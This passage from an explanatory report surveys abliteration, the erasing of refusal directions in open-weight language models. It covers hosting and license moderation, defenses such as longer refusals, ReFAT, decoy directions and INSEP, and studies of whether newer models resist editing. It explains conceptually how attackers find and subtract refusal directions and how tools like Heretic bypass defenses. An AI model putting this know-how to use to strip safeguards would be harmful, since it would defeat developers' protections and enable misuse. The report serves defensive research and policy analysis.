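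Neither census measures harm done with Labonne's model. Dolphin, an unrelated family of uncensored models, was the most common in the applications 10a Labs counted, powering 30% of them. Even for Dolphin, the data cover the applications people built but not any harm they caused.

### Licenses and moderation

Meta's license for Llama 3.1 lets people modify the model and share the result if they pass on the license, credit Llama, and follow a policy that forbids uses such as violence, crime and weapons development. Labonne labeled his release with this license, and Featherless, a commercial host, still offered the model in June 2026. The terms are hard to enforce because Meta cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. The terms can also be lost as people pass a model on. For example, reissbaker's adapter, which modifies one Llama model and was trained on answers from another,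 is labeled Apache 2.0, a permissive license with no list of forbidden uses.

License breaches are common even where they are visible. Lin and colleagues identified 98 uncensored open models behind 52 web applications, and the licenses of 25 of those models did not allow the sites' commercial use.

Lin and colleagues consider uploading an uncensored model a violation of Hugging Face's content policy. If they are right, the company rarely enforces that rule. It relies on user reports instead of screening uploads, and only 16.52% of the models in the census had its "Not For All Audiences" label, which warns visitors but leaves the files available. The site also hosts Labonne's tutorial. People can openly download abliterated models from Hugging Face and GitHub, as WNYC noted, but Representative Andy Ogles described such software as available on "kind of the black market" after members of the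 US House of Representatives watched a demonstration in April 2026.

Removing a model from one account does not remove the copies. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites. Triangle104, an account with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says the models persist through copies elsewhere, though it did not count how many. Three accounts, including Triangle104, had posted 52% of all the compressed copies, so moderators would probably achieve more by dealing with the big redistributors than with individual authors like Labonne.

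## Attempts to make refusal training last, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several ways to make a model's refusals survive editing, which would leave moderators with much less to do. The designs depend on how a model represents refusal, and that turned out to be more complicated than Arditi's group had first described.

### One direction or several

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, a study of jailbreaks in 18 languages, summarize two findings from 2025. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found a family of directions that control refusal, which they call a concept cone. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. The harmfulness signal appears while the model processes the request, and the refusal signal appears just afterward, before the reply begins. A jailbreak can break the link between them, so a model may detect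 that a request is harmful and still answer it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. The kinds included refusals over safety, incomplete questions and tasks the model could not do. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding almost any of the 11 made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The style of the refusal differed between directions, for example a moral objection or a curt statement of confusion.

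Joad and colleagues computed a single direction from a mixture of 11 kinds of refusal. Removing it eliminated 69.5% of Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful requests, while removing a direction computed from only one kind eliminated between 14.1% and 39.1%. Removing the mixed direction eliminated 81.1% of refusals in Gemma and 87.1% in an older Qwen model.

A simplified example shows why mixing helps. Suppose each of the 11 directions is an equal blend of a component they all share and a component of its own, all at right angles to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to what the researchers measured, and each has a similarity of 0.71 with the shared component. Averaging all 11 keeps the shared component and dilutes the others, so the average has a similarity of 0.96 with the shared component.

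Llama still kept about 30% of its refusals, so one direction does not account for all of them. But an editor can erase several directions the same way, and even a dozen are few in a space with thousands of dimensions. A separate harmfulness signal does not protect the model either, because the edit only has to stop that signal from producing a refusal. A more complicated representation makes removal harder only if it is also hard to find or tied to abilities the attacker wants to keep.

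### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues tried to spread refusal over more of the response. Chat models usually refuse in a short, standard form, and the researchers suspected that this concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help, and explains why. They then fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary exchanges.

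Abliteration lowered the original models' refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points, but the retrained models' by less than 10. It also damaged the retrained models more. The MMLU score of the retrained Llama 2 7B fell from 46.4 to 41.8, while the original's fell only from 47.5 to 46.8. An attacker who abliterated a retrained model would therefore get a less useful model that still refused most harmful requests.

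The result is striking, but the largest model had only seven billion parameters. The researchers tried only the standard single-direction edit, not jailbreak prompts, harmful fine-tuning or the removal of several directions. It is also unclear whether their training spread the refusal signal out or just moved it somewhere the standard edit does not affect.

### Refusing without the direction

Another approach is to simulate the attack during training. In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), Lei Yu and colleagues repeatedly erase the refusal direction from the model's activity and train the model to refuse anyway, so it has to learn another way to refuse. Young (2026) reports in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that ReFAT cut the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.

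Yu's group also tested four kinds of jailbreak prompt, but not automated weight editing or harmful fine-tuning. Another group later used Heretic, the automated removal tool, to attack a ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B. The attack succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the unprotected model. ReFAT had trained the model to withstand one form of the attack, and Heretic's more flexible search got around that defense.

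### Decoys

That later test comes from *Decoy Direction Optimization* by Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026). Their method leaves the original refusal mechanism in place and misleads the attacker about where it is. It repurposes a few neurons that contribute little to the model, so that harmful requests trigger a strong signal at a right angle to the refusal direction. An attacker who subtracts the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful requests then finds mostly the decoy.

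For example, suppose the difference between the averages is 3 units along the refusal direction and 30 along the decoy. Its length is √(3² + 30²), or about 30.1, so its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 3/30.1, or about 0.1. Erasing the attacker's direction removes only about 1% of a signal that points purely along the refusal direction, because the fraction removed is the square of the cosine similarity.

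Adding the decoy takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the basic attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.8%, and Heretic's from 88.7% to 18%. An attack that remeasured the direction after each removal succeeded 65% of the time, even against a version of the defense designed to resist such attacks. The best trained defense in the same test did only slightly better, limiting the attack's success rate to 58%.

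Muhamed and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and they assumed the attacker has no copy of the model from before the decoy was added. That assumption fails for models that are already public. If Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a decoy today, anyone could still download the original or Labonne's copy. Decoys are therefore most useful to a developer who adds them before a model's first release.

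### Making the two groups overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that attackers measure. Their method, developed at JPMorgan Chase, starts by measuring how far each request's activity extends along the refusal direction. It then calculates how well this number separates harmful from harmless requests:

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

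If the means are 10 and 2 and each variance is 4, separability is 64/8 = 8. If training moves the means to 6.5 and 5.5 without changing the variances, separability falls to 1/8. The two groups then overlap so much that one can learn little about refusal from their averages.

Erasing the distinction entirely would also remove the model's ability to refuse, so the researchers simultaneously train the model to reproduce its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. The model then has to learn to base refusal on something the standard subtraction does not capture.

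They compared seven defenses, including their own, against five attacks on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score after basic abliteration was 0.052 with INSEP and 0.801 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. After Heretic, the score was 0.171 with INSEP and 0.847 without it.

A model that produces gibberish or refuses everything also gets a low harm score, so the researchers used a score that combines harm with coherence, direct answers, false refusals and general knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.799 across the eight models, and the next-best defense averaged 0.563. ReFAT averaged 0.391, worse than the unprotected models' 0.469.

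This is the broadest comparison of abliteration defenses so far, but it probably makes INSEP look somewhat stronger than it is. The attackers' example requests came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training data. The researchers also did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimizing against the protected model. The decoy method appeared too late for them to include.

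### The fine-tuning gap

Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of their main comparison because it defeated all seven defenses about equally. In a side test on Llama 3.2 1B, a short round of harmful fine-tuning produced a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defense. The best of the seven scored 0.705. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, this may be the most important result in the paper. The test covered only one small model, so it does not prove that every defense fails on every model.

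Defenses built to resist fine-tuning are vulnerable to abliteration. Young cites tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the model Labonne edited, in which abliteration succeeded against such defenses 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% without a defense. An attacker can choose whichever method works, so a defense has to withstand both fine-tuning and abliteration.

### Safety from the start of training

Safety pretraining changes the text from which a model first learns, whereas the defenses above all begin with a finished chat model. Developers can filter out unsafe passages, rewrite them as educational or cautionary material, tag harmful content, and add conversations that contain refusals.

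In October 2025, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues compared versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, trained with different combinations of these steps in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after removing a refusal direction while the model ran. The version that combined all the steps lost the fewest refusals. The version with only filtering and rewriting initially refused more harmful requests than any other, but lost many of those refusals after the edit.

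This suggests that several kinds of safety training together are more durable than one. But the attack may have been weak. It caused no loss of refusals in Qwen3, whereas Muhamed and colleagues' basic attack succeeded 90.7% of the time on the 8B version. A stronger attack might also have defeated the full pretraining recipe. Agnihotri and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or the removal of several directions.

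### Are newer models harder to edit?

If developers' safety training is becoming more durable, abliteration should work less well on recent models. The developer of a newer removal method, which adjusts the weights by optimization instead of erasing a direction, had reported that this was happening. In November 2026, Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer models. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters each, and the fifth was a smaller Qwen pair.

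Young edited every model with several direction-based methods and the optimization-based one. Each method had the same nominal search effort and the same limit on how much it could change the model's ordinary output. An automatic classifier counted how many of 972 harmful requests, set aside for the final test, each edited model still refused. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

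| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimization-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

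After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point below to 37 points above those of the older ones. Only the OLMo result clearly fits the claim that newer models resist this kind of edit. The two OLMo models refused at almost the same rate before editing, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals afterward. The newer Mistral model refused much more often than the older one before editing, but the edits eliminated that difference.

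Differences in design may explain part of this variation. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a further step rescales the entries of each edited matrix's output before it reaches the residual stream, which can restore part of what the edit removed. In the earlier toy example, the edited vector (−1.6, 1.2) had no component along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Doubling its second entry gives (−1.6, 2.4), which has a component of 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.96. When Young corrected one method for this effect, refusals fell in all four models, but the large gap between the two OLMo models remained, and its cause is still unknown.

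How resistant a model appeared could depend on the method used to remove its refusals. Gemma 4 still refused 90.1% of the harmful requests after one direction-based method, slightly more than before the edit, but only 0.6% after the optimization-based method. On Qwen3.8, the best direction-based edit worked better, leaving 14.0% of requests refused, compared with 40.4% for the optimization-based edit.

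Young's results also depended on the study's limits on searching and disturbance, which prevented some stronger edits. People outside the study had no such limits. One publicly available edit of Qwen3.8 refused only 1.4% of the requests, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8% for Young's best version. Both edits' average scores on ability tests stayed within one point of the originals'. Even the Olmo result therefore shows only that the model resisted a particular amount of effort, so it isn't evidence of lasting protection.

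Some of the other differences are weakly supported. Gemma's small increase after direction-based removal came entirely from requests for malicious code, and the newer model refused fewer of the other requests. Young ran each method only once on the larger models. On the small Qwen pair, a second run changed refusal rates by a median of 9.4 points and erased the 14.2-point gap after optimization-based removal. No human checked the classifier's judgments. The study gives good reason to doubt a general trend toward harder removal, but its individual comparisons need repeating. It included no Llama models, so it does not show whether Meta's later releases resist the edit better than Llama 3.1 8B.

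### What this means for open release

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing model weights. Their best reason was that people could already remove refusals cheaply by fine-tuning. Later tests of defenses support this argument, since a developer who blocked abliteration would still have to block fine-tuning. The argument is convincing for skilled attackers, who can manage a training run. It is much less convincing for the many people who will only use a one-command tool or download a finished copy, and the supply of both has grown.

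Meta advises developers to deploy Llama in a system with other safeguards, such as the Llama Guard filter. This makes sense for a company running a chatbot, because it controls the whole system. The filter can catch harmful answers when the model fails to refuse, and the company can update it without retraining the model. But the advice doesn't stop someone from running an edited Llama at home without the filter.

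Other researchers want to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Their strongest argument is that removing refusals cannot reveal what a model never learned. Young cites a study in which an edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50, so the model became much more willing to help but only slightly more capable. Critics can reply that an attacker may supply the missing knowledge later, through fine-tuning or documents, and that the same biology or programming knowledge has legitimate uses. Filtering also does little against harassment or fraud, which mostly require ordinary writing ability. It looks most promising for narrow, specialized dangers. The safety pretraining study does not settle this debate, because it measured models' refusals rather than their knowledge.

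The argument for restricting release is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, block accounts and repair a safeguard after it fails. The usual reply is that one company's restraint achieves little when others publish comparable models within months, and that outside researchers need open weights to find and fix weaknesses like this one. Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Muhamed and colleagues cite a study of biology novices in which 89.6% of participants with access to language models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information (information with both peaceful and harmful uses), despite the models' safeguards. Restriction is most valuable when no public model yet matches a model's dangerous abilities, because even a few months' delay gives others time to prepare.
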